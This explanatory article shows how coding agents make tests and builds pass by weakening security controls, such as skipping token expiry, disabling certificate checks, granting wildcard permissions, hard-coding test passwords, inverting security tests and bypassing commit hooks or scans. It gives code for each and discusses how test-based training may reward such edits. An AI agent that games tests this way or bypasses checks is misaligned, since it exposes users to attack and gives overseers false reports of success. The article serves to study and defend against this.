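# Security-weakening shortcuts that coding agents take to make tests and builds pass

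## How a coding agent works and what counts as a security-weakening shortcut

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it judges the task done. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. Programmers use them to fix bugs, add features and repair software that no longer runs. The agents check much of their work by running the project's automated tests.

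Sometimes the error stopping an agent comes from a security control, which is code or configuration that blocks something unsafe. Examples include checking a user's login, validating user input and verifying a server's certificate. The agent can make the error disappear by fixing whatever triggered the control or by weakening the control. A security-weakening shortcut is an edit that makes a test, build or run succeed by removing, loosening or bypassing a security control or the test that checks it.

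### The loop

A coding agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it, which engineers call the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's version works. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

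Suppose a developer asks for a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent reads the existing code, writes the page, writes a test that requests it, and runs the test. The application requires a login for anything involving invoices, and the test never logged in, so the server returns status 401 (not authenticated) where the test expected 200 (success). The harness adds "expected 200, got 401" to the prompt. The model could sensibly edit the test to log in first, or it could exempt the new page from the login check. Either edit produces a green run, in which every test and build step succeeds, and the model can then report that the download page works.

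Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same process into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Running tests is a common way to verify results. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops work on an ordinary request when it judges for itself that it has completed the task or needs more context. A passing test run weighs heavily in that kind of judgement, but it looks the same whichever edit came before it. The agent also has information from reading the code, and the lines around the login check may make the check's purpose obvious.

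### Why a control shows up as an error message

A unit test is a few lines of code that call one part of a program with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A build turns source files into something that runs. It fetches the project's outside libraries, compiles the code and, in some languages, checks that the code uses data types consistently. Continuous integration is a service that repeats the build and the tests for every proposed change, and many teams will not merge a change until both succeed. OWASP SAMM, a model for assessing how well an organisation builds secure software, recommends that teams consider requiring security tests to pass too.

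*VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents upgrade vulnerable libraries in real projects, illustrates such a pipeline. Its verifier installs the libraries, scans again for the vulnerability, builds the project and runs every test that passed before the upgrade. A skipped or missing test counts as a regression, so an agent gains nothing by deleting a failing test. Seven of the JavaScript projects have neither a type-check nor a build script, so only the tests can catch a breakage there.

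To an agent reading command output, a security control's refusal looks much like a bug. A login check refuses by returning an error status, a certificate check by aborting the connection, and an input validator by raising an exception (a signal that a function cannot continue). Ordinary defects produce the same signals. Development machines also often trigger these controls for harmless reasons. For example, the test server may have a certificate that no recognised authority signed, or the sample data may lack a field that the validator requires. In these cases the control is working correctly, but the agent sees an error that suggests something is broken.

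### Why removing a refusal can leave every test green

Most tests check that permitted things work. If every test in the invoice application logs in before it asks for anything, the whole suite will pass with the login check and without it. The only kind of test that notices the difference is a negative test, one that passes only if the program refuses a forbidden input or request. (OWASP SAMM's *Requirements-driven Testing* uses "negative testing" more broadly, for all testing through misuse and abuse.)

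For *Did You Remember To Test Your Tokens?*, Gonzalez, Rath and Mirakhorli (2020) collected 481 unit tests of authentication from 53 open-source Java projects. In another 81 projects, the only such tests were supplied by JHipster, a tool that generates the skeleton of an application. One of the 481 tests sends a request with the made-up token "wrong_jwt" (a token is a string that a user presents after logging in). It checks that the response status is 200 and that the program has attached no user identity to the request. The status is 200 whether or not the program accepts the token, because the test replaces the rest of the application with a dummy, so only the identity check can show whether the program rejected the token. If an agent deleted that check, the test would pass with any token but would still be named as a test for invalid tokens.

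Exceptions raised during test runs are a rough proxy for how common negative tests are, since an exception is not always a refusal and some functions raise one in normal operation. *Exceptional Behaviors* (Hora and Fraser, 2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python systems and recorded every exception. Among functions that raised any, the median function did so in one in ten calls. The function that validates message headers in Requests, a very popular library for web traffic, ran 1,838 times and raised an exception 15 times. *How Developers Engineer Test Cases* (2021) observed 13 developers writing tests and counted 48 moments when one of them considered a boundary or exceptional case, although two of the 13 never did.

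In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) tested a program that checks whether a published bundle of evidence supports the numbers claimed for it. He disabled the program's refusal statements one at a time to see whether any test would fail. For 75 of the 112 statements, every test still passed. After he added tests for the defects he had already found, the tests covered only 39 of 119 statements. Writing tests for the refusals themselves raised that to 112 of 119. Hill stresses that this is a single program and that he wrote it himself. An agent that deleted any one of those 75 statements would have seen the same passing tests as an agent that changed nothing.

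Even a negative test can miss a broken check, because a different check may refuse the request. One task in *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of agents on security vulnerabilities, requires each configuration change to carry the current version number and a fresh nonce, a value that works only once. The agent left the nonce check broken, but a request that reuses an old nonce can still get the expected error because its version number is also out of date and the version check rejects it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by requiring each security test to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. The tests for 215 of 226 known vulnerabilities met this requirement. Many of the older tests that the benchmark discarded had only searched the source text for a keyword, so an agent could have passed them by adding a comment containing that keyword.

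### Failing open and failing closed

A security check can itself fail, for example when a login check depends on a separate account service that stops responding. The check fails closed if it then refuses the request and fails open if it lets the request through. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers designs that fall back to a less secure state after an error. MITRE says the typical motive is to "fail functional" and save on administration and support.

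An agent's working environment often lacks the account service. A login check that fails closed, meaning it denies access when it hits an error, then refuses every user, and many tests fail. If the agent rewrites the check to treat an error as approval, those tests pass, and a reviewer who skims the code still sees a login check. Even a test that submits a wrong password can miss the change, because the check still rejects wrong passwords while the service is up. Catching the change requires a test of what happens when the service is down.

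Hill's verifier had this kind of flaw. It recomputed a bundle's headline numbers from an evidence file and looked for mismatches with the claimed ones. An outside auditor replaced the file with the four bytes "null" and claimed 9,999 where the true number was 3. The verifier had nothing to compare, so it found no mismatch and reported a pass.

### Omissions and mistaken repairs

Agents write a lot of insecure code by omitting a security control rather than by taking a shortcut. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants wrote Java code for encrypted connections, some of them with an AI assistant, and none of the programs checked that the certificate belonged to the server they connected to. An attacker with a certificate for another site could intercept the connection, but this was an omission because nobody had removed an existing check.

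In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write network software, including programs to reassemble data packets that arrive in fragments. Kimi-2.6, working with a small set of functional tests, wrote three reassembly programs that passed all of them. Attacks succeeded against these programs in 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 decided cases. None of the three checked for overlapping fragments, a classic attack, although the task notes listed the rule. Li and colleagues point out that the tests checked for correct reassembly but never required a program to reject input.

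A mistaken repair is harder to tell from a shortcut, because the agent changes the control. In another *SecProbe* task, an agent fixed a file server so that visitors could no longer reach files outside a protected folder, but unregistered visitors could still read the files inside it. An agent may also drop a check by accident while reorganising code. This is a different kind of mistake, because it weakens the control but doesn't make anything pass.

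*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts 170 security failures into omission, inadequacy (the agent left a defence incomplete) and introduction (the repair itself created a vulnerability). Shortcuts in the application code would mostly belong under introduction, which accounts for 52 cases, or 30.6%. That category includes any new flaw, whether or not it helped to clear an error, so the figure is not the rate of shortcuts.

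### Editing the control and editing the test

Suppose the invoice application does have a negative test, which requests an invoice without logging in and expects a 401. If an agent removes the login check, this test fails. The agent can clear the failure by changing the expected status to 200, deleting the test, or telling the pipeline to skip it. These edits also count as shortcuts, but they do a different kind of damage. If the agent changes only the test, the program is as safe as before, but the next change that breaks the login check will go undetected.

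Agents write some tests themselves as they work, and correcting those tests is normal. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of agents that repair code, therefore records whether a test came with the task or from the agent, and excludes the agent's revisions of its own tests from the count. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) makes similar distinctions for security controls. Its codebook counts switching off certificate verification as weakening, but not an ordinary retry with verification still on, and loosening permissions on files that the agent created can rate as low severity. The codebook also counts proposing to switch verification off, which the definition used here excludes because a proposal is not yet an edit.

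### Reward hacking, and a three-part test for evidence

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting how success is measured instead of doing what was intended. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a program that was supposed to draw random samples from any distribution the user supplied. The program ignored its input and always drew from the standard normal, the only distribution whose output the tests checked.

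Some shortcuts are also reward hacking, and training on test results may encourage them. Others can occur without reward hacking. If a developer writes only "make this 401 go away", an agent that removes the login check has followed the instruction, and much of the fault lies with the instruction. If the developer has decided that invoices should be public, removing the check carries out that decision and is not a shortcut, even if it also makes a failing test pass.

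Motives are hard to read from a code change, so the evidence has to rest on what the edit did. A finding counts as evidence of a shortcut if it shows three things:

1. A control, or a test that guarded one, existed before the edit.
2. The agent removed, loosened or bypassed it.
3. That edit cleared a failure: a test, build or run that had failed then succeeded because of it.

Few kinds of record show all three. A pull request, which is a proposed change laid out line by line, can show the control and its removal, but often not the failure that came before. A log of the agent's session can also show the failure. A count of vulnerabilities in finished code shows none of the three on its own.

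Li and colleagues also had the model MiniMax-2.5 write programs that forward web requests. Attacks on these programs succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to run and 42% of the time when it had tests and could make repairs. Li and colleagues suggest that repairing code to satisfy the tests can open new weaknesses. That may be right, but each setting had only four attacks and three programs, so the gap amounts to about two successful attacks. The model also wrote the programs for each setting from scratch, in separate sessions, so comparing them cannot show that the agent took a shortcut by weakening an existing check to clear a failure. Showing that would take the record of a single session in which the check was present when a test failed and gone when the test passed.

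## The shortcuts in code, and the attack each one opens

The invoice application, an imaginary web service written in Python, can show what such an edit looks like line by line. It keeps its records in a PostgreSQL database and its PDF files in a folder, and a small Node.js program (Node.js runs JavaScript outside a browser) emails the invoices to customers. The application has 40 tests. The settings that the agent changes are real, and most of them take up a single line.

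Most of the resulting flaws have a number in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which scanners and bug reports use as a common label. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). The number describes the flaw but not how it arose, so a check that an agent removed gets the same label as one that nobody ever wrote.

### An expired test token and a disabled expiry check

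When a customer logs in, the service issues a JSON Web Token (JWT). This is a short text containing some claims, such as the customer's number (`sub`) and an expiry time (`exp`), and a signature computed with a secret key. The browser sends the token back in a cookie with every request. Anyone holding the token can read it, but only someone with the key can produce a valid signature for new claims. The service checks tokens with PyJWT, a Python library:

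```python
def read_claims(token):
    try:
        return jwt.decode(token, KEY, algorithms=["HS256"])
    except jwt.InvalidTokenError as error:
        log.warning("%s: %s", type(error).__name__, error)
        abort(401)
```

A year ago a developer pasted a ready-made token, valid for twelve months, into the test for downloading an invoice. One morning the suite fails although nobody has touched the code:

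```
FAILED test_download_invoice - assert 401 == 200
WARNING ExpiredSignatureError: Signature has expired
1 failed, 39 passed
```

The control is doing its job here. According to PyJWT's *Usage Examples*, a program must not accept a token on or after its expiry time, and `jwt.decode` enforces this automatically. The same page explains how to switch the enforcement off, and the agent does so:

```python
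return jwt.decode(token, KEY, algorithms=["HS256"],
                  options={"verify_exp": False})
```

All 40 tests now pass. They also pass if the agent leaves `read_claims` alone and has the test make a new token each time it runs:

```python
def make_token(lifetime):
    expiry = datetime.now(timezone.utc) + lifetime
    return jwt.encode({"sub": "17", "exp": expiry}, KEY, algorithm="HS256")

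def test_download_invoice(client):
    token = make_token(timedelta(minutes=15))
    response = client.get("/invoices/1001", cookies={"session": token})
    assert response.status_code == 200
```

Only the second repair still rejects old tokens. The other 39 tests give the same results for both repairs, even though some of them are negative tests. One sends no token and another sends a token signed with the wrong key. Both requests still get a 401 after the shortcut, because `verify_exp` controls the expiry check, not the signature check.

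The test that separates the two repairs sends a token that is genuine in every respect except its age:

```python
def test_expired_token_is_refused(client):
    token = make_token(timedelta(hours=-1))
    response = client.get("/invoices/1001", cookies={"session": token})
    assert response.status_code == 401
```

With the honest repair, 41 of 41 tests pass. With the shortcut, 40 of 41 pass, and the failure reads `assert 200 == 401`.

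The shortcut helps anyone who gets hold of an old token, perhaps from a server log, a backup or a shared computer. Even a token meant to last 15 minutes would now let a thief download that customer's invoices for as long as the service keeps the same signing key. Changing the key would stop this, but it would also log out every customer.

An agent can also get the tests to pass in less obvious ways, such as by setting PyJWT's `leeway` parameter, which makes it accept tokens slightly past their expiry to allow for clocks that disagree. The documentation's example uses a leeway of 10 seconds to accept a token that expired 2 seconds earlier, and the documentation suggests no more than a few minutes in general. If the pasted token expired at midnight and the agent starts work at 9 a.m., it needs a leeway of more than nine hours. The negative test would then fail, because its token expired only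 one hour ago and would be accepted.

The agent could also paste in a new token with no `exp` claim. According to PyJWT's *API Reference*, the library checks `exp` only if the claim is present, so this token never expires. The edit changes only the test file, and the live service still rejects expired tokens. However, it shows that the service would accept a permanent token if the login code ever issued one. The option `require: ["exp"]` rejects tokens that lack the claim, but it checks only that the claim exists, so a call that also set `verify_exp: False` would still accept expired tokens.

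Setting `verify_signature` to `False` does much more damage. The checks on expiry, audience and issuer default to the value of this option, so they are turned off along with the signature check. Anyone could then forge a token containing any customer's number. In this suite the test with the wrong key would fail, but a suite without such a test would still pass.

The documentation includes a call with `verify_exp` set to `False`, in an example about fetching signing keys. The sample token was valid for only ten seconds in October 2019, so the call would raise an error with the expiry check on, as in the invoice test. Somebody who copies the example into a real service also copies the disabled check.

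Older reports would label this flaw CWE-613, Insufficient Session Expiration. MITRE's *CWE-613* is now deprecated because people had used it for several different problems, including sessions that survive a logout. MITRE suggests CWE-1463 (Insufficient Session Timeout Value) or CWE-1464 (Improper Session Invalidation) instead, but neither name quite fits a program that ignores a reasonable expiry time. MITRE's *CWE-672*, which covers operating on a resource after it has expired or been revoked, fits better, although MITRE asks people to look for a narrower entry before using it.

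### An exception handler that lets the request through

The company that processes card payments sends the service a message whenever a customer pays. It signs each message with a secret that the two companies share, and the service checks the signature before it marks the invoice as paid. The test machine doesn't have the secret, so the test fails before any comparison takes place:

```
FAILED test_payment_marks_invoice_paid - KeyError: 'PAYMENT_SECRET'
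```

The agent wraps the check in an exception handler:

```python
@app.post("/payments")
def payment_received():
    try:
        check_signature(request.data, request.headers["X-Signature"])
    except Exception:
        log.warning("signature check failed, continuing")
    mark_paid(request.json["invoice"])
    return "", 204
```

`check_signature` raises one exception when the secret is missing and another when the signature is wrong. `except Exception` catches both, and in both cases the next line marks the invoice as paid. The test passes because it sends a well-formed message and checks only the invoice. On the live service, anyone who can reach `/payments` can send a message with a made-up signature and get their invoice marked as paid without paying it.

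A more careful agent might catch only the `KeyError`, but looking up a header that the sender left out also raises a `KeyError` and triggers the handler. An attacker can omit the signature and get the invoice marked as paid. A negative test with a forged signature would pass without revealing this, because a wrong signature raises a different exception and the service still refuses it. A test would have to send a message without the header to find the flaw.

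The honest repair gives the test its own secret and leaves the handler out:

```python
monkeypatch.setenv("PAYMENT_SECRET", "for-tests-only")
```

The test then signs its message with that value, as the payment company would, so the real check runs. If the secret ever goes missing on the live server, the check fails closed, and payments stop registering until somebody fixes it.

The matching entry is CWE-636, Not Failing Securely. MITRE lists a false sense of security among administrators as one consequence, which applies here because the code still calls `check_signature`. MITRE also connects the entry to Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, a category in the 2025 Top Ten from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. CWE-347, improper verification of a cryptographic signature, describes the vulnerability more narrowly.

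### Certificate checks switched off for one call or a whole process

The service asks an outside tax office for the current sales tax rates, over an encrypted connection. Encryption is little use if the program at the other end belongs to an attacker, so the client also checks the server's certificate, which ties a name to a cryptographic key. A recognised authority must have signed it. The developers' stand-in for the tax office has a certificate that it signed itself, and the client refuses to connect:

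```
requests.exceptions.SSLError: certificate verify failed: self-signed certificate
```

In Python, the popular Requests library has a parameter for this. Requests' *SSL Cert Verification* describes `verify`, which is `True` by default and makes the library ignore the certificate when it is `False`:

```python
rates = requests.get(TAX_URL, verify=False)
```

The Node.js program that sends the emails also reads the tax rates, and it stops with the same complaint. There the agent can set an environment variable, a named value that a program inherits from the system that starts it:

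```javascript
process.env.NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED = "0";
```

Either line makes the run pass, but the Python setting turns off certificate checking for only one call. The Node.js variable turns it off for every connection in the process that doesn't set its own rule. Xygeni's *Improper Certificate Validation* (documentation from a security vendor) describes this as disabling the check globally. The email program also connects to a mail provider and to the payment company, so a line that the agent wrote to reach a test server has removed the check on those connections too. The closer Node.js equivalent of `verify=False` is `rejectUnauthorized: false`, which a programmer sets on a single request.

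To exploit either shortcut, an attacker must be between the service and the outside server, for example through a compromised router or a false DNS record. With the Python shortcut, the attacker can change the tax rates and read any password or access key in the request. With the Node.js shortcut, the attacker can also steal the mail provider's password and read the invoices as they go out.

This edit can also be selective, ignoring one certificate error rather than all of them. MITRE's *CWE-295*, the entry on improper certificate validation, includes a faulty program that accepts a certificate if verification succeeds or if the only error is a self-signed certificate in the chain. Test servers tend to cause this error. But anyone can make a self-signed certificate with any name on it, so the program also accepts impostors. The same entry describes a router that downloaded its software updates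 with curl's `-k` option, which turns off certificate checks, so an attacker in the middle could have supplied a malicious update.

A client can trust the test server without giving up the check. Requests accepts the path to a file of trusted certificates in place of `True`:

```python
rates = requests.get(TAX_URL, verify="tests/certs/test-ca.pem")
```

Python's `requests` library also reads a certificate path from the environment variable `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`, so nobody has to change the code. Node.js has a similar variable, `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`, which adds certificates to the usual list. CodeQL is a tool that searches code for security flaws, and its documentation page *Request without certificate validation* lists a certificate path among the safe alternatives. The page's unsafe examples include both `verify=False` and `verify=0`, since Python treats 0 as false. A reviewer who searches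 only for `False` would miss `verify=0`.

### Loosened permissions

A permission error means that an account isn't allowed to do something. The shortcut is nearly always to let every account do everything, which clears the error without anyone having to work out which permission was missing. In the invoice service, this can happen in at least four places.

The PDF folder is the simplest. Somebody once ran the tests from an administrator's account, so the administrator now owns some of the files, and the service can't open them:

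```
PermissionError: [Errno 13] Permission denied: '/srv/invoices/1001.pdf'
$ chmod -R 777 /srv/invoices
```

Mode 777 lets every account on the machine read, change and run every file in the folder. An attacker who breaks into an unrelated program on the same server can read all the invoices or replace the bank details on them. The correct fix is to return ownership of the files to the service's own account with `chown`. MITRE classifies this flaw as CWE-732, Incorrect Permission Assignment for Critical Resource.

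Suppose the company then moves the PDFs to cloud storage, where a role lists what the service may do. A test that reads a file fails with `AccessDenied: not authorized to perform: s3:GetObject`. The agent adds this rule to the role:

```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*"}
```

The asterisks stand for any action on any resource in the account. Customers notice no difference, but if the service's credentials leak or an attacker takes over the service, the attacker can delete the backups and start new machines at the company's expense. Before the change, they could only have handled invoices. The error message already includes the permission that the role lacks. The correct rule allows only `s3:GetObject` on the storage area that holds the invoices. This flaw is CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges.

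Cross-origin rules are harder to picture. A browser normally stops a page on one site from reading data from another, unless the other site sends a header that permits it. The company builds a new customer website at a different address, and a test that drives a real browser reports that the browser has blocked the request for lack of an `Access-Control-Allow-Origin` header. An agent may first try the value `*`, meaning any site. Browsers refuse that value for requests that carry cookies, and the test stays red. The next thing to try is to repeat back whatever address the request came from:

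```python
response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Origin"] = request.headers["Origin"]
response.headers["Access-Control-Allow-Credentials"] = "true"
```

The browser's check now passes for every site. If the login cookie's settings let it travel with requests from other sites, a malicious page can fetch the invoices of any logged-in customer who visits it. The two lines bypass the restriction on `*` that was meant to prevent this. The correct fix compares the address with a short list that contains the new website. This weakness is classified as CWE-942, a permissive cross-domain policy with untrusted domains.

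Finally, PostgreSQL has row-level security, a set of policies that decide which rows of a table a connection may see or write. The invoice table has a policy that limits each connection to one customer. A new test creates sample invoices for customers 17 and 18 while its connection is acting for customer 17, and the database refuses the second one:

```
ERROR: new row violates row-level security policy for table "invoices"
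ALTER TABLE invoices DISABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

The application code also filters by customer, so with the database policy off, all the tests still pass and the site looks the same. But if somebody forgets that filter in a new query, the query returns every customer's invoices, which the policy would have prevented. On platforms where the browser queries the database directly, the policy may be the only barrier, in which case turning it off makes the table public. The correct fix is to have the test switch to customer 18 before it creates that customer's invoice.

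An agent can also clear the error without changing the policy by connecting as the table's owner, whom PostgreSQL exempts from the table's policies by default. If the agent makes that change in a settings file that the live service shares, the policy remains in place but no longer restricts the service's queries.

This case is classified as CWE-862, missing authorization. It ranked fourth in the 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, up five places, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*. The ranking covers software in general, regardless of who wrote the code.

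### A test credential that works in production

A test logs in as `test@example.com` with the password `invoice-test` and expects to succeed. The test database is empty, so there is no such customer, and the test fails with `assert 401 == 200`. The agent adds two lines at the top of the login function:

```python
def login(email, password):
    if email == "test@example.com" and password == "invoice-test":
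        return make_session(customer=1)
    customer = find_customer(email)
    if customer is None or not password_matches(customer, password):
        abort(401)
    return make_session(customer.id)
```

This is special-casing, meaning code that checks for a test's particular input and returns the expected answer for it. Special-casing usually gives wrong results for all other inputs, but here those work correctly and the harm comes from the one input the code checks for. The live service runs the same function, so the test password opens customer 1's account there too. Anyone who has had access to the source code can find the password, including former employees and outside contractors, and publishing the code would reveal it to everybody. Attackers who haven't seen the code also try such combinations, because test accounts tend to have predictable names.

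The usual negative test for a login sends a wrong password, which the function still refuses. To catch the special case, a test has to empty the database so that the account doesn't exist, try `test@example.com` with `invoice-test`, and expect a 401. It would still miss any other special-cased credential that nobody thought to test.

The correct fix is to create the customer in the test's setup, with a properly stored password, and then log in through the unchanged function. The test then exercises the password comparison, which the shortcut skipped. MITRE classifies the shortcut's flaw as CWE-798, use of hard-coded credentials.

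Agents and people sometimes make such a branch depend on the environment. If it runs whenever `APP_ENV` is anything other than `production`, the test password works on a live server where somebody set the variable to `prod` or forgot to set it. If the branch runs only when `APP_ENV` equals `test`, the test password doesn't work in either case. The second form is safer, but creating a test customer is just as easy and doesn't need the branch at all.

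### A security test deleted, skipped or inverted

In the cases so far, the service worked correctly and something in the test environment triggered the security control. Sometimes, though, the test fails because the program is wrong.

The developer asks the agent to let accountants see their clients' invoices. The existing code looks up an invoice by its number and its owner. An accountant isn't the owner, so the agent drops the second condition:

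```python
invoice = find_invoice(number)   # was: find_invoice(number, owner=claims["sub"])
```

The agent also writes a test in which an accountant opens a client's invoice. With the test for expired tokens, the suite now has 42 tests, and one of them fails:

```
FAILED test_customer_cannot_read_others_invoice - assert 200 == 403
1 failed, 41 passed
```

This is a true alarm. Any customer can now read any invoice by changing the number in the address. The agent can silence the alarm in several ways. If it deletes the test, the report reads "41 passed". If it marks the test with `@pytest.mark.skip(reason="outdated")`, the report reads "41 passed, 1 skipped", which at least leaves a trace for a reader who looks at the last line. It can also edit the expected value:

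```python
assert response.status_code == 200   # was 403
```

With the assertion inverted, the report shows "42 passed" and the number of tests hasn't dropped. The inverted test is worse than no test, because its name still implies that customers can't read each other's invoices, and it now fails if anybody repairs the program. A later agent that restores the missing condition will see the test fail and may well remove the condition again. An intermediate form is `assert response.status_code in (200, 403)`, which passes whether the program allows or refuses access.

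In this case the agent had already broken the program in the same session, so the edit to the test hides a vulnerability that is open now. The vulnerability is CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, and the key here is the invoice number in the address. The edit to the test has no natural CWE number, because the catalogue describes weaknesses in products and test files usually aren't part of the product.

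The correct fix changes the lookup to accept the owner or the owner's accountant, and leaves the old test alone. Changing an expected value is legitimate when the rule has changed. If the company decided that everyone in a customer's firm may see the firm's invoices, a test that expects a 403 when one colleague requests another's invoice would have to change. The suite should still test that strangers are refused.

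### A failed scan ignored or a commit hook skipped

The last group of edits leaves both the program and its tests alone and changes what happens when a check fails. Many teams run small programs called hooks each time somebody records a change (a commit) in the version control system Git. One common hook looks for passwords and access keys. The agent has written a payment test with the company's real access key in it:

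```
$ git commit -m "Add payment tests"
Possible access key in tests/test_payments.py, line 12. Commit blocked.
$ git commit --no-verify -m "Add payment tests"
```

The option `--no-verify` skips the hook, and Git records the change. The key is now in the project's history, so anyone with a copy of the project can charge cards or read payment records in the company's name. Deleting line 12 later doesn't remove the key from the history. The proper fix before the commit is to take the key out and have the test read it from the environment, or better, to use a key that only works on the payment company's test system. After the commit, somebody also has to cancel the key and issue a new one.

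The other common place is the continuous integration service. It runs each step as a command and looks at the command's exit status, where zero means success. Suppose one step runs `pip-audit`, a program that compares the project's Python libraries with a list of known vulnerabilities and returns a non-zero status if it finds any. The agent changes the step like this:

```yaml
- run: pip-audit || true
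```

Adding `|| true` to a scan command makes the step report success whatever the scan finds, because if the scan fails, the shell runs `true`, which does nothing and succeeds. In GitHub Actions, the setting `continue-on-error: true` has much the same effect. The findings are still in the log, but people have little reason to open the log of a run that passed.

This edit lasts longer than the skipped hook, which affected only one commit. The scan can no longer block anything, including a serious vulnerability discovered next year in a library that was fine on the day of the edit. An attacker can use a published flaw in one of the libraries against the service for as long as the old version stays in place. MITRE classifies the result as CWE-1395, dependency on a vulnerable third-party component. As with the inverted test, no CWE number obviously fits the pipeline setting itself.

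The proper fix is usually to upgrade the library, which is the task agents face in *VulnBump*. If no fixed version exists yet, or the service never calls the vulnerable function, it is reasonable to have `pip-audit` ignore that one vulnerability by its identifier, with a comment explaining why. The scan will still fail on any other vulnerability it finds.

### When the same edit is legitimate, and how it reaches production

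Several of these settings exist because people need them. A service might read an expired token during logout to find out whose session to close, and a developer working alone on a laptop may want to ignore a test server's certificate for ten minutes. CodeQL's *Disabling certificate validation*, which covers JavaScript, accepts that switching the check off temporarily can help when testing software, while CodeQL's page on Python says never to do it. The JavaScript page is closer to how people work, but its exception covers only temporary changes, and a coding agent that finishes its task and ends the session has no later chance to undo the edit.

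eslint-plugin-sdl-2's *no node tls reject unauthorized zero*, a rule that reports the Node.js variable, draws the line at environments. It allows the setting in local debugging if no production or shared environment can inherit it. That is a stricter condition than it sounds. A developer might keep `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` in a file of local settings next to the code. The build copies the whole folder into the package that goes to the live server, and the email program starts there with certificate checks off. Every test passes before and after, since the tests never relied on the check.

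Shortcuts reach the live service more directly through shared code. An edit to a test file or the test's own settings doesn't affect the live service unless it puts a real secret in the project's history. An edit to `read_claims` or `login` takes effect wherever those functions are used, whatever the agent intended. In the expired-token case, the problem was in one line of test data, but the agent changed a function that every customer's request passes through.

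Making the check configurable is a middle course, and opinions on it differ. OpenStack's *Validate certificates on HTTPS connections to avoid man-in-the-middle attacks*, a guideline for programmers on a large open-source cloud project, gives a fixed `verify=False` as its example of incorrect code. It also recommends giving the people who run the software the option to ignore certificate failures, so that they can choose their own level of risk. This makes sense for software that strangers install on networks of their own. For the invoice service, which one company writes and runs, such an option mostly adds one more value that somebody can copy to the wrong place. If the developers want it anyway, the service can refuse to start with it outside a test:

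```python
if SKIP_CERTIFICATE_CHECKS and os.environ.get("APP_ENV") != "test":
    raise SystemExit("Certificate checks must stay on outside tests")
```

A forgotten or misspelt `APP_ENV` then stops the service, and somebody notices the same day.

| Edit | Symptom cleared | Exposure | CWE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the token's expiry check | `Signature has expired` | Anyone with an old or stolen token can use the account | 672 (formerly 613) |
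| Catch every exception around a signature check | `KeyError` for a missing secret | Anyone can send a forged payment message | 636, 347 |
| `verify=False` in Python | Self-signed certificate refused | An attacker on the network path can read or alter that one call | 295 |
| `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` | Self-signed certificate refused | The same attacker can read or alter nearly all of the process's encrypted traffic | 295 |
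| `chmod 777` on the invoice folder | `Permission denied` | Any account on the machine can read or change invoices | 732 |
| Cloud role with `*` for action and resource | `AccessDenied` | Whoever takes over the service controls the whole cloud account | 250 |
| Allow any origin, with cookies | Request blocked by the browser | A malicious site may read a logged-in visitor's invoices | 942 |
| Turn off row-level security | Row violates policy | One missing filter shows every customer's rows | 862 |
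| Accept a test password in the login code | `assert 401 == 200` | Anyone who knows or guesses the password can log in | 798 |
| Delete, skip or invert a security test | `assert 200 == 403` | Customers can read each other's invoices, and no test reports it | 639 for the hole |
| `git commit --no-verify` | Commit blocked | Anyone with a copy of the project has the access key | 798 |
| `pip-audit \|\| true` | Vulnerable library reported | Attackers can use published flaws in old libraries | 1395 |

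## Why training on passing tests could teach the shortcuts

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning on test results, which makes a behaviour more likely when the resulting code passes automated tests. If an edit that weakens a login check passes more often than a genuine attempt to fix the code, this training could make such edits more common. The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers who have studied training runs counted tricks for beating the tests, not edits that weaken security controls.

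### How the training works, step by step

A training task consists of a copy of a software project with something wrong in it, a description of the problem, and tests to check whether the agent has solved it. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) explains how it builds such tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models. The team takes a change from GitHub that fixed a reported problem, separates the repair from its tests, and restores the project to its state before the change. The tests must fail on the broken project and pass on the repaired one.

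Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, describe a complete training run. At Microsoft Research they trained a small model on about 1,500 tasks that another language model had written for real projects. One step of the training goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the tests on the project as each attempt left it. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails.
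3. The program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Attempts that did better than average get a positive number, and the others get a negative one.
4. The program adjusts the model so that everything it wrote in the positive attempts becomes slightly more likely, and everything it wrote in the negative attempts slightly less likely.

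Each adjustment uses 256 attempts across 32 tasks. Kim and colleagues made 200 adjustments in each of five rounds and wrote new tasks for every round.

If five of the eight attempts at a task pass, the average score is 0.625, so each passing attempt gets about +0.77 and each failing attempt about −1.29. If one of the five passed because the agent switched off an expiry check, as in the invoice application, it gets the same +0.77 as the four legitimate repairs. That number applies to the whole attempt, so training makes the line that disables the check more likely, along with the commands the agent used to read the files. The Qwen Team acknowledges that, in its own training, tests on the final state of a project can show that a change passes, but not whether the agent arrived at it by legitimate engineering.

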